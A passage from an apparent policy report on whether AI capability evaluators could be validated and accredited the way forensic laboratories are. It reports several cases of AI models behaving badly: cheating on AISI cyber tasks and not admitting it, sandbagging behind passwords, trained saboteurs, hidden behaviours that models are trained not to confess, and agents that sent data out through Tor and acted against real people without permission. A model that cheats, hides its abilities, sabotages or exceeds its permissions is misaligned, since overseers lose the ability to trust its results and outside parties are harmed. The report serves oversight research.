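Validation is harder to schedule because models are improving quickly, and an evaluator that had to wait for outside approval of each new range would always be testing models with an old one. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and models released since then have exceeded the trend. Even at 4.7 months, task length would roughly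 double in the time it took to build Zero Energy, and grow about sixteenfold in the 19 months that a digital forensic unit in UKAS's data took, on average, to gain accreditation.

### A setup error in the hardest range

Zero Energy also had a fault, which AISI disclosed in its technical report. AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network and break into the network's outer machines first. But the router was misconfigured, so a model could disguise its connections as coming from inside and reach the protected services directly.

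The error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result is weaker evidence that they could have taken over the network from the outside. The error probably matters less for the comparison between models, because if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the newer models still did something it could not. They also had to do original security research to take over the network from that position, and AISI had not seen models do such research in its earlier ranges.

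The forensic Code would require a laboratory to investigate such a fault and disclose it, and AISI did much of this in its technical report. An evaluator with less confidence, or one whose client had to approve the report, might have been tempted to leave the fault out. A duty to declare every departure from the validated method, with its likely effect on the result, is one of the easiest parts of the forensic regime to copy. It would take little effort and would not depend on solving the harder problems of validation.

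The fault also shows the limits of design review. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security architecture. The mistake was in the configuration, which a design review may not cover. A validation in the forensic sense would have tested whether a machine outside the network could reach the protected services, which might have taken an afternoon.

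### AI systems as graders

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to mark other models' work. A person can check whether a run produced the right password, but a single run can use tens of millions of tokens, so nobody could read dozens of runs closely. Written answers in biology need an expert's judgement, and experts are scarce and expensive.

AISI used an AI monitor to measure how often models tried to cheat in its cyber tasks. The monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and flagged any attempt to go outside the rules. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had already identified to estimate how many it missed. According to The Decoder, the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

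This is a small validation study with known cases and an estimated error rate, which an evaluator can use to correct the result. If a monitor misses a share *m* of real cheating and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest runs, the true rate is (observed rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*). As a hypothetical example, if the monitor missed 20% of cheating and never gave a false alarm, GPT-5.4's observed rate of 14.1% would mean a true rate of 17.6%. If the monitor also flagged 5% of honest runs, the true rate would be about 12%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds, which is correct only if false alarms are rare.

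By the same arithmetic as for the 59 runs, a monitor that catches all of 59 known cases of cheating probably misses no more than 5% of cases like them. But people had already found those cases, so they may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published capability results. It cannot rule out missed cases by asking the models, which did not consistently admit to cheating, or by relying on their written reasoning, which often did not mention it.

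*The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a joint bulletin from the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, explains how existing standards apply to AI tools. An accredited organisation has to tell its accreditation body when it starts using AI in its assessments, and explain what the system does and how far it relies on it. If it uses the system to evaluate something, it has to validate the system and train staff not to trust the output too readily. It may not delegate a final decision on conformity to an AI system.

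For an AI evaluator, this probably means that a validated grader could score runs or flag suspicious ones, but a person would have to decide whether the evidence shows that a model is below a threshold. That division of work is reasonable, but a person who sees only the grader's summary may just be approving its conclusion. The evaluator would also have to record the exact version of the grader and repeat the validation when it changes. A grader from the same company as the model under test might share its blind spots, so the known cases should include work by models from several companies.

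### Can it be done yet?

Those who think validation is feasible can point to several practical tools, including a fixed set of reference models that an evaluator reruns whenever it alters a test. If a reference model's score jumps, the test has probably become easier. These runs need not be expensive. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower price, 59 reference runs would cost about $70. No company can withdraw open-weight models, but they can't calibrate the top of the scale, where the most capable models are.

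Researchers could also train a model to have a particular capability, hide it, and test whether an evaluator can elicit it. This would supply some of the missing ground truth. AISI has already run a similar exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model). A capability planted this way may be easier or harder to find than one that develops in ordinary training, so a good result would be encouraging but not conclusive.

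Shared software would make tests easier to repeat. METR's Task Standard gives evaluators a common format for tasks, and AISI's Inspect lets different organisations run and score the same tests. An evaluator that adopted such a test could rely on someone else's validation data and check only that the test worked in its own setup. But a fault in shared software would affect everyone who used it.

Accreditation can also allow for change through a flexible scope, which covers an organisation's competence to modify its methods within set limits instead of listing every version. An evaluator with a flexible scope could have started using Zero Energy as soon as it had done its own checks. UKAS takes a similar approach to software updates in forensics. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back AI evaluation and may be harmful if nobody updates them. They propose a standing group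 of independent researchers within the EU's institutions to keep the standards current.

Sceptics object that all of this improves the measurement without showing that it predicts harm. Nobody knows how much of a model's ability a typical evaluator misses, or how closely success on a simulated network corresponds to success on a real one. If an accreditation body called such a test "validated", readers would assume the test had also been shown to predict harm. Sceptics can also point to digital forensics, where laboratories struggled to validate methods with far clearer right answers.

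On present evidence, an evaluator could validate a narrow finding, such as that a model failed all 59 attempts on a named network with stated tools and a stated budget, but not yet the broader claim that the model is unable to take over company networks. An accreditation scheme could cover the narrow finding now, as long as the certificate did not appear to cover the broader claim.

Measuring how often negative findings are later overturned would help settle whether evaluators can support the broader claim. Researchers could collect published findings that a model could not do something, retest the same models six months or a year later with the best tools then available, and count how many findings they overturned. If they overturned none of 59 independent findings, the reversal rate would probably be below 5%, and readers would have good reason to trust the methods used. If they overturned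 a third, those methods would be unfit for purpose, however well documented. The researchers would need the original versions of the models, which companies often retire, so a rule requiring companies to preserve them would be useful.

For cyberattacks, evaluators could also compare scores on cyber ranges with the results of authorised attacks on real systems. AISI has made a start by spending two weeks using models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of its own research platform, where it found a previously unknown flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's staff guided the models, so the exercise did not test what a model can do alone, but the target was a working system that nobody had designed as a test.

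Realistic testing can itself be dangerous. AISI gives models internet access in some cyber tests and switches off the developers' filters, to match what a capable attacker could do. On 28 July 2026 its security monitoring detected data leaving one of these test systems through the anonymity network Tor, and AISI found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations without permission. In biology, no one can ethically check whether a high score on a virology test leads to a working weapon. Evaluators will therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether people with a model's help do better at harmless laboratory tasks, and an accreditation body should expect them to claim less.

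## Whether evaluators can be tested on cases with known answers

Even a sound test gives wrong results if an evaluator runs it badly, and an assessor who only reads the evaluator's procedures may not notice. Proficiency testing, which the Code requires of forensic laboratories where a suitable scheme exists, checks this more directly. The organiser gives every participant the same material and compares each result with an "assigned value", the best available estimate of the right answer. AI evaluators have no regular scheme like this, but governments and researchers have tried several parts of one.

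### How organisers score the results

When results are numbers, organisers usually turn each one into a z-score:

z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation for proficiency

The assigned value can come from how the organiser made the material, from a reference laboratory's measurements, or from the participants' own results. The standard deviation for proficiency sets how much disagreement the organiser will tolerate. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable.

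Suppose three AI evaluators test the same model on the same simulated network. The organiser has set an assigned success rate of 45% and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points (both figures are invented).

| Evaluator | Reported success rate | z from the organiser's values | z from the group's own average and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| B | 44% | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| C | 62% | 2.8 | 1.1 |

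Evaluator C's result is questionable, and C should look for the cause. For example, C may have counted cheating as success or given the model too large a budget.

The last column shows what would happen if the organiser had no independent answer and used the group's own average (about 49%) and standard deviation (about 12 points). C would pass easily, because its own result pulls the average up and widens the spread. Nobody could fail in a group of three, because the largest z-score possible with this method is (*n* − 1)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of participants, which gives 1.15 for three. At least six must take part before anyone can score above 2, and at least 11 before anyone can score above 3. A field with only a handful of evaluators therefore needs an independent answer.

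The organiser also has to specify the number of runs. If the true success rate is 45%, an evaluator that did everything right but ran the task only ten times would, by chance, fall outside the satisfactory range more than half the time. Reducing the random error to 3 points, half the tolerated deviation, takes about 275 runs.

### What known-answer tests show in digital forensics

*Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues, 2022) reports a test that the US standards institute NIST gave to volunteers. It used two invented cases, a possible murder and a possible theft of intellectual property. Participants downloaded a copy of a phone or a computer's hard drive and answered 24 multiple-choice questions about it. The phone case drew 77 participants and the hard-drive case 102. Nobody answered every question correctly in either case, and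 the average number of correct answers was about 19 for the phone and 18.5 for the hard drive.

The examiners did well on basic tasks. All 77 phone examiners identified the app in which the user had discussed a possibly illegal deal. But only 27 of them could say how many Wi-Fi access points the phone had logged, and only 12 of the 102 hard-drive examiners could say how many times a certain application had been "in focus".

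On one question, about Korean word-processor documents on the hard drive, 56 examiners answered wrongly and 31 correctly. Most commercial tools mistook a system file for such a document. An organiser who relied on agreement between participants might have adopted that mistake as the assigned value. AI evaluators who share testing software could agree on a wrong answer in the same way.

Guttman and colleagues did not design the study as a proficiency test, and it is a poor guide to the whole field. Only about a fifth of those who registered returned results, and some laboratories did not take part because they worried about how NIST would use the study. The usual marks of quality made little visible difference to scores. Phone examiners who had passed a proficiency test in the past five years averaged 19.5, compared with 19 overall. Their earlier tests may have been too easy to separate good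 examiners from weaker ones, but the sample is too small to be sure.

In 2021 Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested whether background information changes what examiners find. They gave 53 examiners, mainly from Norway, the same 3GB evidence file and four to five hours to analyse it, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*. All the examiners read that someone had leaked confidential information. One group also learned that the suspect had confessed. Another learned that the suspect had sided with workers in a wage dispute, a weak hint of guilt, and a third received information pointing to innocence. A control group got only the basic scenario.

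Sunde and Dror chose 11 traces in the file, such as emails, documents and chats, and counted how many each examiner reported. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that none of the traces was complex, but no examiner reported all 11. About a quarter reported four or fewer, and two-thirds reported between five and eight. The innocence group reported the fewest, and the group with the weak hint of guilt reported significantly more. Oddly, examiners who knew about the confession did about the same as the control group.

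Examiners with identical information also disagreed. The most consistent group scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.80 counts as strong agreement and anything below 0.667 as inadequate. The size of the bias is uncertain because each group had only about 13 people, assuming the groups were equal. The low agreement is harder to dismiss, although NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) notes that two examiners may find different subsets of the relevant information because there are often several ways to search. To score a search, an organiser therefore has to plant the material and list it beforehand.

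A proficiency test that supplied only the evidence file, with no background information about the suspect, would not detect this kind of bias. An AI evaluator who knows that a company expects a reassuring result could be biased in the same way.

The Forensic Science Regulator has had to commission some tests because no suitable ones existed. For cell site analysis, it worked with the Forensic Capability Network, which supports police forensic work, on an exercise for police forces and companies. The exercise covers radio surveys, in which analysts measure the signals from phone masts. Participants compare their performance with their own requirements and with that of other units. The network stressed reflective practice and called it a "Collaborative Learning Exercise", but the exercise also assesses participants' proficiency. Taking part supports compliance with the Code, and the Regulator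 monitors who does. This is probably a sensible start in a field new to regulation, since a harsh test could scare off the laboratories that most need it.

### Announced and blind tests

In an announced test, the laboratory can give the work to its best examiner, allow extra time and have a colleague check the answer. In a blind test, the material looks like an ordinary case, so the result reflects ordinary work. Sunde and Dror recommend blind tests with fake cases for this reason.

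Announced tests overstate laboratories' competence most when they are easy. All 102 examiners who took NIST's hard-drive test would have had perfect scores if it had consisted only of the four questions that everyone got right, and 88% would have scored zero if it had consisted only of the hardest question. Either way, most examiners would have had the same score, so the test could not have ranked them. A laboratory's statement that it passed a proficiency test means little without the pass rate and some idea of the test's difficulty.

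To test an AI evaluator blind, a company could send it a model whose abilities the test organiser already knows, disguised as a new one. An embedded evaluator would be hard to fool because its staff can read internal documents and talk to the people who built the model.

AI researchers also use the word "blind" in a weaker sense, meaning that the investigators do not know which models have a flaw. The investigators still know that they are being tested and that some of the models are probably flawed, so in forensic terms these are announced tests.

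### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes has come closest to running the kind of joint exercises that laboratories run. It took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) identifies three joint exercises that the network has published and finds no later ones as of November 2026.

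The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint testing exercise in November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a "proof-of-concept" that tested one model. The second exercise, in February 2025, included tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network published a third, on AI agents, in July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, which did not include the United States, and three subjects, which were leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

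These exercises were meant to develop shared methods. In a proficiency test, by contrast, every institute would run the same evaluation and have its result compared with an answer known in advance. In the third exercise, only three members ran the cybersecurity evaluations, one of them the EU's AI Office (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025)). An institute can also take part by helping with the design or contributing a language, which is useful but does not show that it can run a cyber test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* therefore recorded separately, for each institute in each exercise, whether it had authority over the design and whether it ran any models.

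The network has experience getting institutes in several countries to agree on common tasks, which an organiser of proficiency tests would need. But it would also have to compare the institutes' results publicly, which governments may be less keen on.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a known flaw into a model and ask someone else to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Because several teams examined the same model, the game had the basic design of a proficiency test. Most later games have used only one team or AI system as the investigator,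 so they are better for comparing methods than for comparing evaluators.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game most relevant to dangerous-capability evaluation. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The organisers could use the password to confirm what these models could really do. The other models were honest, but could have harmless quirks that might look suspicious. A second team of three or four people then had to say which models were hiding ability, or sandbagging. To win outright, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagging model and at 50% or less for every honest one, and give understandable evidence for each accusation.

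After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed a guilty model and judged all three honest ones guilty. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they got two right. Tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. The test was difficult and the opponent determined, and the team included people from an institute that governments and companies rely on. But Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to calculate an error rate from one team and so few models.

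*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. A company researcher who has a similar role in its real audits worked with an automated auditing agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher classified all five models correctly within the two-hour limit. The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because evidence from individual conversations got lost among thousands of others. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

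Scores from different games are not comparable, so these do not show that Anthropic's auditor is better than the team in the sandbagging game. The saboteurs in the auditor's game had no training in hiding what they did, whereas the organisers of the sandbagging game built their models to defeat the investigators.

Tests can also vary in difficulty in ways their descriptions don't reveal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Each behaviour appears in four versions, which differ in how the researchers trained the model to have it and how they trained the model not to confess. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the most effective additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded more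 than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped much less on models that had learned the behaviour from examples, and with the stronger training against confession its advantage largely disappeared.

An organiser could therefore make a test much easier by changing the training method, without changing the flaw. The scoring rule also affects the difficulty. The AuditBench investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, which would be lenient for an evaluator whose report has to reach one conclusion.

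Hints make a similar difference. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), investigators had to tell which of two nearly identical models had learned harmful behaviour. With one group of methods, they picked the right model every time when the opposing team gave them hints, while results with other methods varied more. The experiments included simple image classifiers as well as language models, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well those methods would work on a frontier model.

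People can also do badly when they audit a record of research instead of a model. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that in 104 audits, 25 auditors did not distinguish sabotaged from honest research significantly better than chance, though pooling their audits caught more of the sabotage.

### What stands in the way

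The small number of evaluators creates a problem of anonymity as well as a statistical one. If five organisations took part, readers of an anonymous table could probably soon work out which scores belonged to which organisation, and an evaluator that depends on its reputation might decline to participate. Some forensic laboratories avoided NIST's study for much the same reason, even though it did not score participants individually.

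A game with five models is also too short to judge an evaluator, because one who gets 80% of such judgements right would classify all five correctly only a third of the time. With 20 models, half of them flawed, and a pass mark of 15 correct answers, that evaluator would pass about 80% of the time and someone guessing would pass about 2%. But at the pace of the first phase of the sandbagging game, 20 models would take 640 person-hours, or four people working full time for four weeks. At the Anthropic auditor's pace, they would take a day, plus the automated work.

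Another difficulty is that evaluators keep many of their tasks private so that AI companies cannot train models on them, and they may not want to share them with an organiser or a rival. The organiser could write new tasks for each round, use them once and publish them afterwards as practice material. Published games such as AuditBench can already be used for practice, but they are unsuitable for a real examination because evaluators can study them in advance.

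The hardest problem is that there is no agreed true value for what a frontier model can do. An organiser can establish a success rate for fixed tools and instructions, but a good evaluator is supposed to look for better tools and instructions. In the invented example, C may have reported 62% because it was better at elicitation than the organiser, and scoring it by z-score would penalise it for this. If C's runs show real successes, without cheating or extra help, the assigned value was too low.

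Tests of elicitation therefore need to be scored differently. The organiser could compare each evaluator with the best performance anyone has demonstrated with the same model and budget, and mark down only those who fall well short. This would be a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and later results could raise it.

Computing costs depend mostly on the model. At the costs reported for AISI's ranges, 275 runs would cost each evaluator about $330 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $46,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A cheap open-weight model is enough to check whether an evaluator can run a test properly, but not whether the evaluator could get the best performance from a stronger model.

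### What a first scheme could test

Scoring is the easiest part of an evaluator's work to test. An organiser could send each evaluator the same 60 records of completed runs, including honest successes, ordinary failures, runs where the model cheated and runs where a broken task made success impossible. The organiser would know the correct label for each because it had built the tasks and planted the faults. Nobody would need access to a company's models, and the organiser could report missed cheating separately from false accusations.

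The same exercise could repeat Sunde and Dror's experiment on a small scale. Some records could carry a note that the company expects the model to fall below its threshold, and others a note that staff are worried about the model. There are too few evaluators to divide into groups, so each would see both kinds of note, and the organiser would check whether the notes changed their answers.

Next, evaluators could run the same open-weight model on the same new task, with the same tools and budget, and report a success rate. The z-score works well for this test because the organiser has specified everything that should affect the result. A wrong answer would point to a fault in the evaluator's equipment, record-keeping or scoring. If two evaluators cannot agree on this success rate, they should not compare their results on a frontier model.

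A test using models with hidden abilities could follow once organisers have learned to keep the difficulty steady between rounds. It should include models that are simply weak as well as models that are hiding abilities, since the investigators in the sandbagging game accused every honest model. A pass would be evidence only that an evaluator can find planted abilities.

Blind tests would have to come last, because they need companies to cooperate and evaluators to agree in advance that some of their work may be a test. They would also take a lot of staff time, since even one disguised model a year could occupy a small evaluator for weeks.

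## Whether accreditation stops wrong results

A blind test given to both accredited and unaccredited laboratories would show whether accreditation reduces errors. The Regulator's annual reports contain no such comparison. The compliance surveys measure whether laboratories meet the Code, and reports of quality problems are a poor substitute for an error rate. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026) counts 183 such reports in the year to July 2025, including 54 in digital forensics and 46 in biology. Biology includes human DNA analysis, where compliance is almost complete, while most digital work falls short of the Code. The two fields could still have very different error rates, since the counts are not adjusted for the number of cases each handles and accredited laboratories may be better at noticing their mistakes.

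Assessors do bring some problems to light. The Forensic Science Regulator (2018) noted that several laboratories reported problems that year because UKAS required them to. But the most detailed evidence on wrong results comes from a few failures serious enough to prompt an official investigation.

### Randox Testing Services

Toxicology laboratories test blood in batches, along with quality-control samples whose drug content they know. If the controls give a wrong reading, the laboratory should repeat the batch. In January 2017 Randox Testing Services told the Regulator that it had found manipulated control data at its Manchester laboratory, apparently altered to make failed batches look as if they had passed. It suspended and later dismissed two employees. Tully, then the Regulator, eventually advised that results from the affected drug tests at both Manchester and Belfast were unreliable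 from November 2013 onwards.

Randox Testing Services held the appropriate accreditation, but the usual quality checks missed the manipulation of its test data. Randox says in its *RTS Update on the Manchester Incident* that UKAS inspected it numerous times while the manipulation was apparently under way and found nothing untoward, and that audits by other forensic companies and checks by defence experts missed it too. The company has an interest in showing that the manipulation was hard to find, but Tully also says the usual checks failed. The manipulation came to light after someone raised a concern about the data in one drug-driving case, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Coordinated police operation underway to retest manipulated forensic tests from Randox Testing* (2017). Randox investigated and reported itself.

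Randox says it volunteered to have its Manchester laboratory's accreditation suspended, but the law firm Burton Copeland quotes the Crown Prosecution Service as saying that UKAS removed the accreditation on 21 March 2017. Positive samples from Manchester then went to Randox's Northern Ireland laboratory for retesting, until investigators found problems there too. Randox itself partially suspended that laboratory's accreditation, according to Police Professional's *Forensic test firm suspends lab services as 6,000 ‘manipulated’ toxicology reports retested*.

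By December 2018 the police had identified more than 10,500 cases that the manipulation might have affected. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *National operation to retest manipulated forensic samples continues* (2018) says nearly 4,000 had gone for retesting by then, and the police had dropped about 2,300 because a new result was unlikely to change the outcome. Of the 2,700 cases fully reviewed, at least 90 had a different outcome. Prosecutors discontinued 50, and magistrates' courts overturned convictions in the other 40. Four more cases had gone to the Court of Appeal, where one appellant had won outright and another had received a lighter sentence.

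Ninety out of 2,700 is about 3%, but this is not the laboratory's error rate, because the police gave priority to the most urgent cases and a wrong measurement does not always change a verdict. Some drugs also break down in storage, so a driver who was over the limit in 2015 might have tested below it in 2018.

The allegations never reached a criminal trial. In November 2024 Greater Manchester Police ended its investigation of seven suspects, citing an "unprecedented mass of materials" and a lack of money to analyse it, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (2024).

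Tully argued that no reasonable set of standards could be guaranteed to stop determined malpractice by skilled staff. UKAS responded by putting more emphasis on "vertical audits", in which an assessor follows the records of one case from beginning to end. This is more likely to reveal manipulation than watching people work, since anyone hiding something will follow the procedure while an assessor is in the room. But the assessor still has to choose an affected case. If manipulation affected 2% of cases and an assessor followed 20 chosen at random, there would be a two-in-three chance that none was affected.

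### An accredited method that was not good enough

UKAS accredited Synlab Laboratory Services in December 2018 to measure drugs in the blood of suspected drug-drivers, where a conviction depends on the concentration being above a legal limit. The Forensic Science Regulator concluded that Synlab's drug-driving results could not be considered accurate and reliable, although investigators found no manipulation. The Regulator's *Lessons learnt review* (2024) describes what went wrong.

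In June 2019, two months after Synlab began casework, UKAS found that the laboratory was not fully following its procedures for duplicate tests and control samples. Synlab voluntarily suspended its accreditation. A consultant then judged its methods valid in theory, and UKAS reinstated the accreditation in August after another assessment. The next UKAS visit, in July 2020, was remote because of the pandemic and did not cover drug-driving work.

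In November 2020 a defence expert found problems in one batch. UKAS assessed Synlab several more times and at one point recommended reinstating its accreditation if the lab made certain corrections. An independent scientific adviser then found major weaknesses in the test method and quality control. The authorities rescinded all 1,778 results that Synlab had reported as above the limit, and in January 2023 UKAS withdrew the accreditation retroactively for the whole period.

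UKAS had therefore noticed a real warning sign in 2019 but let Synlab resume work without finding the deeper problem. Synlab's initial validation had shown that the method worked satisfactorily, and its results in outside proficiency tests did not establish whether its casework was reliable. Key Forensic Services, which subcontracted the work to Synlab, had also sent it blind samples spiked with drugs. These revealed differences in how Synlab decided whether to accept a result, but Synlab attributed them to one member of staff. A blind test is of limited use if the laboratory can investigate its own bad result and reassure the customer.

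### Speed estimates and reference materials

One of the two "significant referrals" in the Regulator's latest annual report concerns the estimation of vehicle speeds from CCTV. In October 2023 the Regulator learned of unsatisfactory results in proficiency tests. It found 37 police organisations and 11 companies doing this work, none with the required accreditation. By April 2024, 15 of the police organisations had suspended the work, but all 11 companies were still supplying evidence.

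Calculating speed from video is sound in principle, because speed is distance divided by time, but each step can introduce errors. Suppose a car moves 6 metres over ten frames (the numbers are invented). An examiner who assumes 25 frames a second will calculate a speed of 34 miles an hour. If the recorder captured only 20 frames a second, the correct speed is 27. In a 30-mile-an-hour zone, this mistake could make a lawful driver appear to be speeding. Examiners also have to choose which pixels mark the car's position, and several software packages may handle the footage.

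These poor results show that proficiency tests can expose problems before assessors arrive, although they did not come from accredited laboratories. They do not show how many speed estimates in real cases were wrong. The Forensic Science Regulator had already warned that test organisers may deliberately make the material difficult, so a poor result does not necessarily mean poor routine work.

The other referral involved Key Forensic Services, an accredited company. Drug-driving laboratories use certified reference materials to make calibrants, which set the measuring instrument's scale, and control samples, which check that scale. From June to September 2024, the company mistakenly used the same batch of reference material for both in its drug-driving tests.

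Suppose the supplier had labelled a batch as 100 units when it contained only 90. An instrument calibrated with it would report 100 whenever a driver's blood contained 90. A control sample from the same batch would also read 100, so the check would pass. A control sample from a different batch would probably expose the error.

Key itself reported the mistake, and the Regulator commissioned an independent review, which found that the mistake had not invalidated any results. One reason was that the materials came from suppliers accredited to ISO 17034, the standard for producers of reference materials, so accreditation made harm less likely even though it did not prevent the mistake.

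### The laboratory that lost its accreditation

The accreditor of Washington DC's Department of Forensic Sciences acted forcefully, but only after others had found the error. In the McLeod case, the department's firearms examiners wrongly concluded that two cartridge cases had come from the same gun. Managers also erred by treating the comparison as inconclusive. Experts hired by federal prosecutors audited the firearms unit's work and concluded that the cartridge cases came from different guns. An earlier inquiry into a complaint had recommended no further action, according to the department's *Addendum Report of Complaint Inquiry Review*.

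The accreditor was ANAB, an American counterpart of UKAS. The laboratory's latest certificate, issued in October 2020, covered both firearms and digital evidence (ANAB, 2020). Six months later, Sale (2021), ANAB's vice president for forensics, told the laboratory's director in *Immediate Suspension of the Department of Forensic Sciences’ ANAB Accreditation* that ANAB had "credible evidence" of deliberate concealment from its assessors, misrepresentation and fraudulent behaviour. Sale relied on the prosecutors' audit and ANAB's own records. Accreditation ended on 2 May 2021, and the laboratory stopped its forensic casework.

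The city then hired a consultancy to find out what had gone wrong. SNA International's *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report* (2021) also concludes that the cartridge cases came from different guns, and it identifies 33 areas that failed to meet accreditation standards. The firearms training appeared to include no practice with bullets or cartridge cases known to come from different guns, a gap that an assessor could have found by reading the curriculum. Without that practice, trainees could learn to see similarities without learning when to rule out a match.

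The digital evidence unit had ten of the 33 areas, more than any other unit. ANAB had accredited it in 2019, but it used unvalidated methods and had no records showing that its staff were properly trained. SNA reviewed 24 of its cases and found no errors, so breaking the rules does not necessarily produce wrong answers. But even if the 24 cases were a random sample, finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, so SNA was right to recommend a larger outside review.

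ANAB's sanction was powerful but imprecise. The biology and chemistry units also lost their accreditation, although SNA thought they could make their remaining corrections within weeks. The fingerprint unit did not regain its accreditation until January 2025 (DC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Bowser Announces Reaccreditation of DC Department of Forensic Sciences Latent Fingerprint*, 2025).

### Which failures assessors can find

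| Kind of failure | Example | What exposed it | What periodic assessment can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural slip | Key's use of one batch for two purposes | Key's own report | The slip, if the assessor samples the right records |
| Faulty material | None confirmed in these cases | Not applicable | Missing independent controls or an unsuitable supplier |
| Misconduct | Alleged manipulation at Randox | A concern about one case, then an internal investigation | Inconsistent records, but rarely careful concealment |
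| Inadequate method or training | Synlab; Washington's firearms unit; speed estimation | A defence expert; prosecutors' experts; proficiency tests | Missing validation or training, and sometimes a weak method |

Assessors did not make the decisive discovery in any of these cases, but the sample is biased. If an assessor finds a fault before it affects a case, there is no scandal to investigate. UKAS's thousands of findings in digital forensics probably include some faults that would have produced wrong results.

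Assessment works best for procedural slips because the assessor can compare the laboratory's records with a written rule. An assessor can also check that the laboratory would notice a bad batch of materials, without testing the batch.

Misconduct is much harder to detect because the records may be false. It also happens in fields with strong technical standards, such as DNA testing. In June 2026, a former DNA analyst in Colorado pleaded guilty to four felonies, including perjury and forgery, after accusations that she had manipulated and omitted data to speed up testing. Her work called hundreds of criminal cases into question, according to the Associated Press's *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* (2026).

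A method that is wrong in principle can be the hardest failure to find, because a laboratory may follow it perfectly, keep excellent records and still get wrong answers. An assessor can object only if someone has established the right method. Assessors do sometimes object. In 2015 the Washington laboratory's DNA unit had its accreditation suspended because of how it interpreted mixtures of several people's DNA. But if the whole field shares a mistake, assessors drawn from that field are likely to share it too.

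### Whether records make later correction possible

A defender of accreditation can reply that no system prevents every error, and that the records accreditation requires let someone find and correct mistakes later. Randox is the best example for this view. Investigators could work out which tests were unreliable and when the problem began, and trace the affected cases across 42 police force areas. Most of the blood samples still existed, so other laboratories could retest them.

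Correction was slow, however. England and Wales had only 12 fully qualified toxicologists able to report casework, and Tully expected retesting to take two to three years. The criminal investigation had so much material that the police could not afford to analyse it. Records are of little use without the money and expertise to go through them.

Synlab's records were enough to discredit its results but not to replace them. Reviewers examined the raw data for every case and could not reliably tell which results met the required standard. The laboratory had routinely destroyed some samples after testing, and many others had degraded. Key retested 97 samples and could confirm only 15 as above the limit. Nobody can now prove that the other 82 drivers were over it when the police took their blood, though they may have been.

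The defence of accreditation is right that wrong results can be corrected, provided that the original material survives. It is weaker on how they are discovered, because someone outside the laboratory's normal quality checks often had to have a reason to look. In the Synlab case, the defence expert had both a motive to look and a right to see the data.

### The same failures in AI evaluation

AI evaluators can make all four kinds of mistake. The router error in AISI's Zero Energy range was a procedural slip. A task that no model can solve is the equivalent of a faulty reference material. An evaluator could make a mistake much like Key's by adjusting an AI grader on a set of transcripts and then checking it on the same transcripts, because an error in the transcripts' labels may carry through both steps.

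Misconduct could be as simple as discarding runs that gave an inconvenient answer. An assessor could look for this with a vertical audit, choosing one published success rate and tracing it back to the log of every run, including those the evaluator excluded. Weak elicitation is the most likely example of a method that is wrong in principle, and an assessor might find no sign of it in the records.

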